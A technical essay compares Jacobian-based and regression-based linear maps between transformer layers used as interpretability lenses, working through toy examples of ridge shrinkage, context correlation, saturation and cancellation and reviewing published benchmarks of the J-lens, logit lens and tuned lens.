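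Quemy measured two small models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, mostly on states averaged over all occurrences of a token and projected to 16 dimensions. The $R^2$ score covers only the part of each move that differs between tokens. At the last layer, the transport map explained 39% of this part in Pythia-160m and 90% in Pythia-410m. At the first layer of Pythia-160m, its $R^2$ was $-0.15$. A least-squares regression on the same points would score at least as high in each case. Quemy estimates that one third of the move at the last layer of Pythia-160m is beyond any linear map, so the best linear map would explain about two thirds, well above the transport map's 39%. Before training, the transport map explained 97% of the move at that layer.

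The transport matrix is also symmetric by construction, whereas $W$ need not be. Yun and colleagues found that the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of their fitted update matrix were similar in size. This alone is weak evidence about how the layers act, because a matrix of pure noise would also split about equally, and their fit has almost no penalty to suppress noise in the weak directions. Their comparison of repairs is more informative. With 7 layers of Llama 3.1 8B removed, the unrestricted regression reached 60.0% accuracy, while LinearPatch, an earlier repair that allows only symmetric matrices, reached 53.3%. However, LinearPatch also fixes the directions along which its matrix may stretch the state, so the symmetry constraint may not explain the whole difference.

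## Finding out why the two maps disagree

When $W$ and $J$ differ on a trained model, the difference may come from the model or from a mismatch in how the two matrices were computed. Such mismatches are common and easy to correct, so it makes sense to rule them out before looking for a cause in the activations.

### Making the comparison fair

Both maps must start from the same state and end at the same state. "Layer 12" has to mean the vector leaving block 12 in both computations. The targets also need checking, because many published Jacobians stop at the penultimate layer while regressions usually predict the last one. If those were compared directly, the effect of the last block would look like a difference between methods.

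The source positions have to match too. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* leaves out the first four positions of each text and the last one. The last position has only itself as a target, so including it adds a matrix close to the identity to $J$. The project also averages the Jacobians within each text before averaging over texts. A regression normally pools all tokens, which gives longer texts more weight unless one cuts every text to the same length or weights each token by one over the length of its text. With its conventions settled, the project's code reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B at a cosine similarity of 0.9984, which still corresponds to a difference of about 6% of a vector's length.

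The choice of target positions causes more trouble. The usual recipe for $J$ sums over all later positions, but regressing the same sum on $h$ makes $W$ partly measure how much text is left, and nothing in $J$ corresponds to that. With 111 usable positions, the sum has 111 terms at the first position and one at the last. Because the average final state is not zero, the sum is systematically larger early in the text, and any trace of position in $h$ helps to predict it. Using a single target for both maps, such as the same position or the next one, is cleaner. If several targets matter, one can compute both maps for each target, then average each map over the targets with the same weights.

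The texts should be identical. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* compares a lens for a 33-billion-parameter model with a lens for a version of that model whose expert weights are stored in a 4-bit format. Both lenses use the same 200 texts, byte for byte, and the same source layers and target. Nearly everything outside the expert weights is also identical, so compressing those weights must account for almost all of the difference between the lenses.

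Constants also need equal treatment, which means either giving each matrix its own best constant or comparing predicted departures from the mean. Comparing $Jh$ with $Wh + b$ would be unfair because only the second includes a constant.

Sampling noise remains after all this, and it always makes the two matrices look further apart than they are. To remove its effect, split the texts into two halves, compute both maps on each half, and multiply the two differences together instead of squaring one of them:

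$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(W_1 - J_1)\,\Sigma\,(W_2 - J_2)^\top\big].$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out of the product. If the regression is unpenalised and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations is held fixed, the product's expected value is the true squared difference, weighted by $\Sigma$.

### Why cosine similarity misleads

The cosine similarity between $J$ and $W$, with each matrix flattened into a vector, mostly measures the residual connection. Write $J = I + A$ and $W = I + B$, where $I$ is the residual connection's contribution. If $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal to each other and to the identity, and each has the same Frobenius norm as the identity, the cosine is still 0.5.

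The identity's share also changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, the ratio of the size of $J - I$ to the size of $J$ for a single layer falls from 0.963 to 0.518 as depth increases. If two matrices had unrelated learned updates of these relative sizes, their cosine would be about 0.07 at the first ratio and 0.73 at the second. The raw cosine between the two maps could therefore rise tenfold with depth even if their learned updates were unrelated at every layer.

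So it helps to subtract the identity first. In the Olmo project, the path of the lens over training became monotone once the identity was subtracted. The amount to subtract depends on the target. If $J$ sums over target positions that include the source position, it contains the identity once. If $J$ averages over pairs of positions, it contains only a small multiple of the identity, and if the target is the next position, it contains none.

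After subtracting the identity, we still need to determine which of the remaining differences matter. Suppose $W$ and $J$ differ by 0.1 along a direction in which activations have variance 1, and by 5 along a direction in which they have variance 0.0001. The plain squared difference is 25.01, nearly all of it from the second direction. Weighted by variance, it is 0.0125, with four fifths from the first direction. The weighted figure is a better summary for ordinary text because it equals the extra squared error from predicting with $J$ instead of $W$. Dividing it by the variance of the update $y - h$ shows whether it is large.

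Someone who plans to push the model along a vector $v$ should instead compare $Wv$ with $Jv$ directly, because the weighted error can be tiny even if $Wv$ and $Jv$ are completely different.

### Ridge shrinkage

A ridge penalty shrinks the fitted slopes most in the directions where activations vary least. To test whether this explains the disagreement, one can plot the slope of $W$ along each principal direction of the activations against the variance in that direction. If the penalty is the cause, the slopes fall off where the variance drops to about $\lambda$, and that point moves when $\lambda$ changes.

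Refitting with a different penalty $\lambda$ takes little compute because it reuses the same covariances. If the disagreement between the two maps depends strongly on $\lambda$, it comes from the fit. For example, in a direction with a true slope of 1 and a variance of 0.0001, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the fitted slope from 0.01 to 0.09. In a direction with the same true slope and a variance of 1, the same change raises it only from 0.990 to 0.999.

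Removing the penalty altogether would bring back the noise that it was there to suppress. A better option is to shrink $J$ in the same way. With plenty of data, the penalised regression gives $W\Sigma(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$, so the fair partner for it is

$$J_\lambda = J\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The difference between the two is then only $W - J$, reduced in the directions where the data cannot determine it. If the penalty was on the update, this step applies to $J$ minus the identity, which is added back afterwards.

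### Correlated context

A regression slope includes the effect of anything that correlates with $h$ in the text. This is usually visible when the target is further ahead. For a target ten tokens later, $J$ includes only what attention carries forward from the source position, while $W$ also includes whatever the two positions share because they come from the same passage.

A simple control shows roughly how strong the effect is: it uses the same layer as source and target, and predicts the state one position ahead. $J$ is then exactly zero, so a nonzero $W$ on held-out text can only come from context.

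For real pairs of layers, one can add the states at other positions to the regression:

$$y \approx W_c\,h + V c + b.$$

In the earlier example with $y = 0.5h + c$ and a correlation of 0.8, adding $c$ to the regression lowers the slope on $h$ from 1.3 to 0.5, which is $J$. In a transformer, the full context is too large to add. With 128 positions and $d = 4{,}096$, the other states contain 520,192 numbers, while a sample of 200 such texts has only 25,600 tokens. One has to compress the context first, for instance into a few hundred principal components of the preceding states.

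The added states must all come from the source layer. Suppose attention computes $a = 0.5h + c$ and the later state is $y = h + a$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1.5, because $h$ also acts through $a$. If the regression includes $a$ as "context", the slope on $h$ is 1, because the coefficient on $a$ accounts for the effect of $h$ through $a$.

Adding only part of the context to the regression can also move the slope on $h$ further from $J$. Let $y = 0.5h + c_1 - c_2$, where all three inputs have variance 1, $h$ has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are uncorrelated. With both $c_1$ and $c_2$ left out, their effects on the slope cancel, so $W$ and $J$ are both 0.5. Adding only $c_1$ changes the slope to $-0.17$. If the slope moves towards $J$ and then settles as more context is added, that is good evidence for this cause, but a single change in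 either direction is not.

Randomising $h$ avoids the problem of measuring context at all. Add a normally distributed random vector $\varepsilon$ to the state, run the remaining layers, and regress the result on $\varepsilon$ instead of on $h$. The noise is independent of the text and exactly normal, so Stein's identity applies to it even though the activations themselves may be far from normal:

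$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(F(h+\varepsilon, c),\,\varepsilon\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon)^{-1} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(h + \varepsilon,\, c)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the Jacobian averaged over slightly displaced states, and it approaches $J$ as the noise shrinks. Regressing the change from the clean run, instead of the whole noisy output, removes the variation between texts and makes the estimate far more precise. For a quick check, it is enough to add noise along one direction $v$. This estimates $Jv$ and needs only a modest number of runs.

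The size of the noise matters because a Jacobian is accurate only for small perturbations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the Jacobian's prediction with the next layer's actual response and finds an error of about 5% for perturbation coefficients below 0.1. Relative error caused by curvature alone would shrink as the perturbation got smaller, so a steady 5% probably includes something else, such as rounding. The Jacobian of a map across many layers is likely to be accurate over a smaller range of perturbations.

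### Saturation

Some parts of a network behave like switches. An attention head that puts 99.99% of its weight on one position barely responds to a small change in its input, but a large change can move all the weight elsewhere. Derivatives therefore miss this switching almost entirely, while regression can capture it.

The function $y = \tanh(10h)$ is close to $-1$ for negative $h$ and close to 1 for positive $h$, and it rises steeply in between. If $h$ lies near $-1$ half of the time and near 1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, the derivative is almost zero at nearly every observed value, so $J$ is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. $W$ is about 0.99, because the two clusters are about 2 apart in both $h$ and $y$. There is no context in this example, so the whole difference comes from the non-Gaussian term. The regression gives substantial weight to the region around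 zero, where the function rises steeply but the density of $h$ is below $10^{-21}$.

Starting from $h = 1$, the two maps predict the following changes in $y$:

| Change in $h$ | Actual change | From $W$ | From $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.00000003 | −0.099 | About 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.0001 | −0.495 | About 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.99 | About 0 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.98 | About 0 |
| −4 | −2 | −3.96 | About 0 |

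$J$ correctly predicts that a small nudge has no effect, while $W$ gives the correct change for a full switch from one cluster to the other. But $W$ predicts a large effect at half a unit, where there is almost no effect, and twice the real change beyond the second cluster.

Two plots can reveal saturation. The first shows how the activations are distributed along the direction in question, and two separate clusters are a warning. The second shows the response as the state is pushed by increasing amounts. A response that stays flat, rises suddenly and flattens again is a switch. The noise test also works, because curvature makes the slope depend on the amount of noise, whereas correlated context does not. The table gives the results for one example of each cause, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and no penalty in the noise regressions.

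| Example | $J$ | $W$ | $W$ with context added | Noise slope, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Noise slope, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge: slope 1, variance 0.0001, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Context: $y = 0.5h + c$ | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saturation: $y = \tanh(10h)$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.48 |

Real activations will usually show a mix of these patterns. Large noise also produces states that no text produces, so a slope that changes with $\sigma$ may partly reflect how the model responds to such states.

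Outliers can make the two maps differ in the opposite direction. Suppose 999 of 1,000 tokens have variance 1 and a slope of 1, and the remaining token lies at $h = 100$, where the output has levelled off at 10. That token accounts for about 91% of the variance of $h$. It pulls the regression slope down to 0.18, but $J$ stays at about 1 because the outlier has only a thousandth of the weight in the average. If dropping a few tokens changes $W$ this much, those tokens are causing the disagreement.

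The *R-lens* partly corrects for saturation by replacing the local slope with the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point. In the tanh example, this would give an average of about 1.01, close to $W$. It works there because the switch is at zero. If the two clusters were near 0 and 2 instead, a line from zero would describe neither well.

### Cancellation

In the cases so far, at least one of the two maps describes something that happens in the model, but both can fail at once. Let $y = ch$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $h$. The state $h$ affects $y$ in every context, but the average derivative and the regression slope are both zero, so $W$ and $J$ agree exactly even though neither describes any individual context.

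The regression explains none of the variance, which is a hint, but pure noise in $y$ would give the same result. $J$ provides no hint, so one has to compare the typical length of $\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}v$ across the individual Jacobians with the length of its average, $Jv$.

Ostrow and colleagues build a theory of the Jacobian lens on this comparison. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the derivative of the final state $\tau$ positions ahead with respect to the source state in context $c$, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau = 1, \dots, H$. Their lens starts one position ahead, so it leaves out the source position and the identity that comes with it. For a direction $v$ of length 1 they define

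$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert J v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response. The *lag coherence* $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the response points the same way at every later position, and the *context coherence* $\rho_c$ is 1 if it points the same way in every context. Both fall towards zero as responses cancel.

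Suppose a push along $v$ changes one output coordinate by 4 and 2 at two later positions in one context, and by −3 and 1 in another. The average size is $a = 2.5$. Averaging over positions gives 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so $\rho_\tau = 0.8$. Averaging over contexts gives 1, so $\rho_c = 0.5$. The product $2.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$ is 1, which is the length of $Jv$. The same cancellation of denominators happens for every direction, so the largest singular value of $J$ is

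$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

$J$ therefore gives more weight to directions with large responses that agree across later positions and contexts. The overall topic of a document might be such a direction, but the type of the current word changes too quickly to be one. The formula is true of any collection of matrices, so it yields a prediction only if we know which features of a model have high coherence.

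Ostrow and colleagues tested that on a task where they could set the coherence. Three hidden states each move around a ring of two or eight places. The tokens reveal the states only some of the time, so a model that predicts the next token has to keep track of them. The researchers derived the best possible predictor mathematically and trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on the same task.

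For the ideal predictor, the strength of a hidden state in the lens has a closed form:

$$\sigma = \frac{|\alpha|\,r}{|1 - r e^{i\theta}|}, \qquad r = |\alpha|\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

Here $|\alpha|$ is the share of a belief that survives one step, $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a token reveals the states, and $\theta$ is the angle by which the state moves around the ring per token. With $|\alpha| = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the strength is 2.31 for a state that stays put and 0.38 for one that jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every step. The model retains information about both equally well, but the alternating signs in the second case cancel in the average over later positions.

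The trained transformers mostly followed the theory:

- When the hidden states differed in how long they persisted, the lens directions identified them in order of magnitude in every training run.
- When they differed in speed, the order matched the lag coherence in every run at the first of the two source layers and in all but one run at the second.
- When each token also carried keys that could flip the states shown in the next token, the order matched the context coherence, but the transformer's coherences covered a narrower range than the ideal predictor's. Several lens directions also followed other variables, such as whether the current token revealed the states.

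In a further test, the theory predicted how persistent one state must be to overtake another in the lens. The prediction was exact for the ideal predictor and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformer, in opposite directions at the two layers. These results support the theory only for small models on a simple task, which Ostrow and colleagues name as the main limitation.

### Strong directions and activation variance

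None of the three factors measures how much activations vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional example that a direction selected by $J$ can carry almost any share of the variance. In every context, the two directions produce equally strong responses. The response to the first is always the same, but the response to the second flips sign at random between contexts and alternates in sign from one position to the next, so the average keeps only the first direction. If the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the only direction in $J$ carries about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian.

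In this example $W$ equals $J$ because the sign flips are independent of the activations. Regression weights errors by variance, but cancellation can still occur, even along the direction with the most variance.

Ostrow and colleagues connect the result to Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the space of J-lens directions never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance. That finding is compatible with the result but does not test the theory, because the proof allows any percentage.

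To compare the mean Jacobian with the matrices that go into it, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 individual Jacobians each for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the middle block to the last, one token ahead. In all four models, the leading singular values of the mean fell outside the range of those of the individual matrices. This can happen when the individual matrices stretch different directions. Suppose half of the Jacobians stretch the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. Each matrix stretches one coordinate ten times as much as the other, but the mean stretches both by 0.55.

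The texts came from 16 deliberately varied datasets, including six languages, program code, contracts and recipes. Jacobians from a more uniform corpus would probably resemble their mean more closely.

### Clustering and squaring

One remedy for cancellation is to average only over similar cases, as the eight-cluster lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does. This is the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. They choose the cluster weights by how well the combined lens shows a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get a small or negative weight.

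A weighted combination of the clusters' matrices is still a single matrix, so it applies the same response to every state. If one cluster has a gain of $+1$ and another has $-1$, weights of $+1$ and $-1$ stop them from cancelling, but the combined map then has the wrong sign in the second cluster. Keeping the matrices separate and comparing them is better for diagnosis.

Regression within clusters can also show why the maps disagree. In the tanh example, the activations within each cluster are normal and there is no context, so the regression slope equals the average derivative and drops to nearly zero. All of $W$'s 0.99 came from the difference between the clusters. Clustering can separate contexts only if the state itself contains some trace of them. If $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ independently of $h$, every cluster of $h$ contains both signs and every average is still zero.

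Squaring before averaging works even without such a trace. Write $J_c$ for the Jacobian in one context. The matrix

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[J_c^\top J_c\big]$$

gives $v^\top M v$, the expected squared size of the response to a small push $v$. With random gains of $\pm 1$ it equals 1, although $J$ is zero. Expanding the square gives

$$v^\top M v = \lVert Jv\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (J_c - J)v\rVert^2,$$

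so the ratio $\lVert Jv\rVert^2 / v^\top M v$ is the share of the squared response that survives averaging. It is 1 if all contexts respond identically and 0 if they cancel completely. Anyone who publishes an averaged Jacobian could report this ratio for the directions they rely on.

*JLD* uses the matrix $M$ in a vision model to measure how different two images look. It estimates $M$ from 100 unlabelled images in about 35 seconds, and independent repeats give nearly the same leading directions. Of the 384 directions in the early features, 64 account for 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity. Weighting the features with $M$ raised the rank correlation with human judgements on one image database from 0.784 to 0.850. The comparison is with unweighted features, so it does not show that squaring works better than ordinary averaging, and results on images may not carry over to text.

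Squaring also discards the direction in which the output moves. Without it, $M$ can identify the pushes that matter but can't replace $J$ in a lens or predict the result of steering. The filter of Yan and colleagues, which keeps the pairs of positions with the largest squared responses, retains the output direction. But it averages the pairs it keeps, so strong responses of opposite sign still cancel.

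Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses to address cancellation between positions. Each lens multiplies each response by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging over $\tau$. At $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary lens. At $\omega = \pi$ it reverses the sign of every second response, so a response that alternates in sign from token to token adds up while a constant one cancels. On the toy task, each setting of $\omega$ picked out the hidden states that changed at the matching speed. The lenses have not been tested in a large model, where they might pick out fast-changing information such as syntax.

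### Maps between layers do not chain

Within a single context, the chain rule lets one multiply the derivatives of successive layers to get the derivative across many layers, provided one sums over the routes through all the intermediate positions. When the target is at the source position, there is only one route, because a later position cannot affect an earlier one.

The average Jacobian across several layers can differ from the product of the layers' average Jacobians. Suppose two successive layers each multiply their input by a gain that is 2 or 0, depending on the context, with equal probability. If the two gains are always equal, the combined gain is 4 or 0, so its average is 2. If one gain is 0 whenever the other is 2, the combined gain is always 0. In both cases each layer's average gain is 1, so the product of the averages is 1. With ten layers whose gains are all 2 or all 0 together,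 the average combined gain is 512, but the product of the averages is still 1.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions the map transmits with appreciable strength, falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole stack. It is unclear from the definition of the product whether its factors are Jacobians from one text or means over many. If they are means, 6.7 need not equal the effective rank of the average end-to-end Jacobian. The product also leaves out the context, as do the mean Jacobians in the same paper.

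Regression maps chain under a condition that one can check. Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the states at three layers, let $W_{12}$, $W_{23}$ and $W_{13}$ be the regression matrices between them, and let $e$ be the error left after regressing $h_3$ on $h_2$. Then

$$W_{13} = W_{23}W_{12} + \mathrm{Cov}(e, h_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_1)^{-1}.$$

The maps chain exactly when the error of the second regression is uncorrelated with the first state.

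This condition holds in the example with gains of 2 and 0. Let $h_1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the gains. The regression slope for the first layer is 1. For the second layer it is 2, because $h_2$ is nonzero only when the gain is 2 and so identifies the context. The product is 2, which is also the slope of a direct regression from $h_1$ to $h_3$.

The condition fails when the first and last states are also related through something other than the middle state. Let $h_2 = h_1 + u$, where $h_1$ and $u$ are independent and each has variance 1. Let $h_3 = h_2 + c$, where $c$ arrives from another position and equals $h_1$. The fitted slope is 1 from $h_1$ to $h_2$ and 1.5 from $h_2$ to $h_3$, so their product is 1.5, but the slope fitted directly from $h_1$ to $h_3$ is 2. Transformers probably violate the condition often, because the state at one position holds only part of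 the context and attention keeps bringing in information from other positions, which $h_1$ also helps to predict.

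## Using the maps to read intermediate results

Most people who compute one of these maps want to use it as a lens. A good lens should show the model's intermediate results, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In tests on Anthropic's Claude models, the J-lens did this best and the tuned lens worst. This result alone doesn't show that derivatives are better than regression for reading a state, because the two lenses also differ in other ways. Closer comparisons are less one-sided.

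### Scoring a lens on known concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, typos and associations. Each prompt makes the model work out an intermediate concept, a single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output. In a couplet, for example, the concept is the rhyme the model plans before it writes the second line.

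The researchers apply each lens at one chosen position per prompt. A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and *pass@k* is the share of concepts recovered. Their overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a concept whose best rank was 10 would score 0.5 on its own, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic axis.

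The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step questions and associations and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets. In those two sets, the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives no hint of the concept.

The score is lenient because a lens gets credit if the concept ranks high enough at any layer. If a lens ranked 100,000 tokens at random, independently at each of 25 layers, a given concept would have only a 0.25% chance of reaching the top 10 at some layer, but a 22% chance of reaching the top 1,000. The score also doesn't measure whether the lens displays the concept at the right depth, or what else it displays there. Checking either requires looking at individual prompts.

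### From color to Mars to red

One of the two-step prompts has the intermediate result "Mars" and the answer "red". Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up.

The J-lens first shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on. "Mars" appears lower in its ranking at some layers, but a reader who looks only at the top token would conclude that the model had computed the answer almost from the start.

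The same pattern appeared on other prompts. When Claude had to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ without writing out the calculation, both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. On the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens predicted the next letter of the sequence. On a couplet and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens predicted whitespace.

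Gurnee and colleagues attribute these readouts to how the tuned lens is trained. The lens learns to infer from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, and then outputs the most likely token of that kind.

Arithmetic provides a stricter check on the J-lens because the order of the steps is known. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. None of the three ranked highly in the first third of the layers. After that, 21 reached first place at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. If the lens only predicted the final answer early, 49 would have appeared before 21 and 42.

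### The best predictor is the worst reader

The ranking reverses when the lenses are scored on agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. On Claude, the tuned lens matches this distribution best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is the worst of the three through most of the network, behind even the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weaker next-token prediction as a feature. Predicting the next token conflicts with showing intermediate concepts at a position where the model is still computing "Mars", since a lens that ranks "Mars" first there mispredicts the next token. The J-lens also won the separate test on intermediate concepts, which supports their view.

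*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives a more extreme example from an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The averaged Jacobian carries states across 39 of the model's 64 layers. The top token in the resulting readout matches the model's final one only 2% of the time, and the transported state has a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the actual later state. Yet on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" appears at the top of the readout, although the word is not in the prompt.

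The explanation offered there is that over so many layers the individual Jacobians differ in most directions, so averaging them cancels most of the response and leaves only the few directions that are consistent across prompts. This is the context coherence of Ostrow and colleagues in a large model, though the evidence here is a single riddle. If it holds more widely, we can't use measures of overall fidelity, such as the explained variance of the later state, to judge whether a lens is usable.

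### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions that two lenses assign to the same token, averaged over the vocabulary, and how closely the two lenses' readouts agree on ordinary text.

In the first third of the layers, every pair of lenses gives different readouts. But the directions of the tuned lens and the logit lens have a cosine of about 0.9, so the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity. Its readouts differ from the logit lens's almost entirely because of its constant, and without the constant, the divergence between the two falls to nearly zero.

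Gurnee and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that the tuned lens ignores its input in these layers, because an identity matrix passes the whole input on. Only the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens is independent of the input. This advantage comes from the constant, which corrects the average prediction by the same amount for every state. The correction improves the match with the model's output but provides no information about a particular prompt.

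If Anthropic trained its tuned lens as Belrose and colleagues did, starting from the identity and stopping early, an exact least-squares fit could be quite different from the identity despite the cosine of 0.9.

The J-lens directions are nearly orthogonal to the other two sets at these depths, because they lie in a low-rank subspace. Between about layers 38 and 58, their cosine with the logit lens directions rises quickly from near zero to about 0.7. The readouts still disagree. When two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.7, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length 0.71, which is large enough to allow different rankings. In these layers the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses.

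From about layer 62, the J-lens and logit lens readouts converge, while the tuned lens continues to show the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three show the next token, so the choice of lens makes little difference.

### Nanda's explanation

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, attributes the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to its use of regression. When a state contains the concept "basketball", regression finds the best guess about the final state in such cases, including whatever the later layers usually compute when basketball comes up. The derivative instead describes the effect of an infinitesimal push towards "basketball". Nanda argues that such a small push cannot trigger any further processing, so the derivative reflects only what the state contains now.

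A small example shows how much of this follows from the mathematics. Let $h$ be 1 if a state contains "Mars" and 0 if it does not, and let $c$ be 1 if the text asks for a color. A later layer adds "red" when both are true, so the strength of "red" is

$$y = h\,c.$$

Let $h$ be 1 when a state contains "Mars" and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be 1 when the text asks for a color and 0 otherwise, and let the output for "red" be $y = ch$. Suppose 1% of states contain "Mars", and the text asks for a color in 10% of those cases and in 1% of the others. The regression slope is the average of $y$ with "Mars" minus the average without it, which is 0.1. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is $c$, so the averaged Jacobian $J$ is the average of $c$ over all texts, about 0.011. Regression links "Mars" to "red" about nine times as strongly as the averaged Jacobian does.

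This supports the first half of Nanda's argument. Regression picks up later results that tend to accompany a concept, in this case because questions about color are more common where "Mars" is present.

In a text that includes a question about color, the derivative is 1, so the later layer turns even an infinitesimal push into "red". $J$ is small only because it averages over texts, and most of them don't include such a question. This averaging removes the later step. Regression also averages over texts, so $W$ and $J$ would both be 0.011 if questions about color were equally common with and without "Mars".

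The general formula also shows that when activations are normally distributed and the context is independent of the source vector, $W$ equals $J$ however nonlinear the later layers are, so regression captures exactly as much later processing as the derivative does. The size of the push matters when activations are not normally distributed and a later step works like a switch, as in the earlier tanh example, where $W$ was 0.99 and $J$ was almost zero. Nanda's account is right for a model whose later layers look up facts in this all-or-nothing way.

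The R-lens usually recovers intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens, even though it gets the effects of small changes wrong. This is evidence against the idea that recovering these concepts depends mainly on getting small changes right, but it isn't decisive, because the R-lens's advantage could come from less noise in early layers. The result does show that a matrix can be used to read a state well without being a true average derivative.

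### Why the comparison is not clean

Nanda treats the tuned lens as a regression between residual streams, but it differs from the least-squares map $W$ because its loss compares token probabilities. At a position where the model will answer "red", that loss is lower when the lens shows "red" at every layer. A least-squares fit to the final state has to reproduce all the high-variance parts of that state, including parts that do not affect the next token. It might therefore keep more of what the tuned lens discards, or it might skip ahead to the final answer just as much.

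The tuned lens also has a constant term, which the J-lens lacks. In early layers, this constant accounts for nearly the whole difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. Its role is less clear in the middle layers, where intermediate concepts appear. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it cannot favour "red" on one and whitespace on another, but it could lower the scores of fragments that would otherwise rank high in the readout of every state. Removing it from the tuned lens, or adding $b_J$ to the J-lens, would show how much it matters.

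The tuned lens predicts the final output at the same position, while the J-lens's target also includes all later positions. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to those later positions, since same-position versions perform only slightly better than the logit lens.

Reading only the same position cannot fully explain the tuned lens's results, because the logit lens has the same restriction and still recovers more concepts. Something in the tuned lens's training must therefore make it worse at this task than using no fitted map. The loss is the most obvious candidate, but the published scores are not enough to separate its effect from that of the constant term or of regression itself.

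Later positions seem to matter less on Qwen3-8B. When Yan and colleagues restricted the Jacobian to the same position, recall of intermediate concepts fell by only 9%. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the end of the stack, the lens ranked the true next token first. The count was 0.94 for the ordinary J-lens, 1.00 with only same-position derivatives and 0.63 without them. Same-position derivatives thus account for most of the next-token prediction, as one would expect, and much of the concept reading. But these tests don't include a logit lens or a tuned lens, so they don't show how much better the J-lens performs than either on this model.

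A clean test would fit $W$ by least squares to the same target state as $J$, using the same positions and texts. It would apply both matrices without a constant term and score them on the same six sets of prompts. Two existing comparisons are closer to this test than the comparison with the tuned lens is.

### The template lens

The first comes from Gurnee and colleagues themselves, who wanted a lens for words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's states at the last position of those passages to get a mean $\mu_w$ for each word $w$. The word's *template* at a given layer is

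$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small ridge term. To read a state, one projects it onto every template and ranks the words.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance is called *whitening*. It gives less weight to directions in which all states vary a lot. If $\mu_w - \mu$ is $(1, 1)$ and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25, the template without a ridge term is $(0.25, 4)$.

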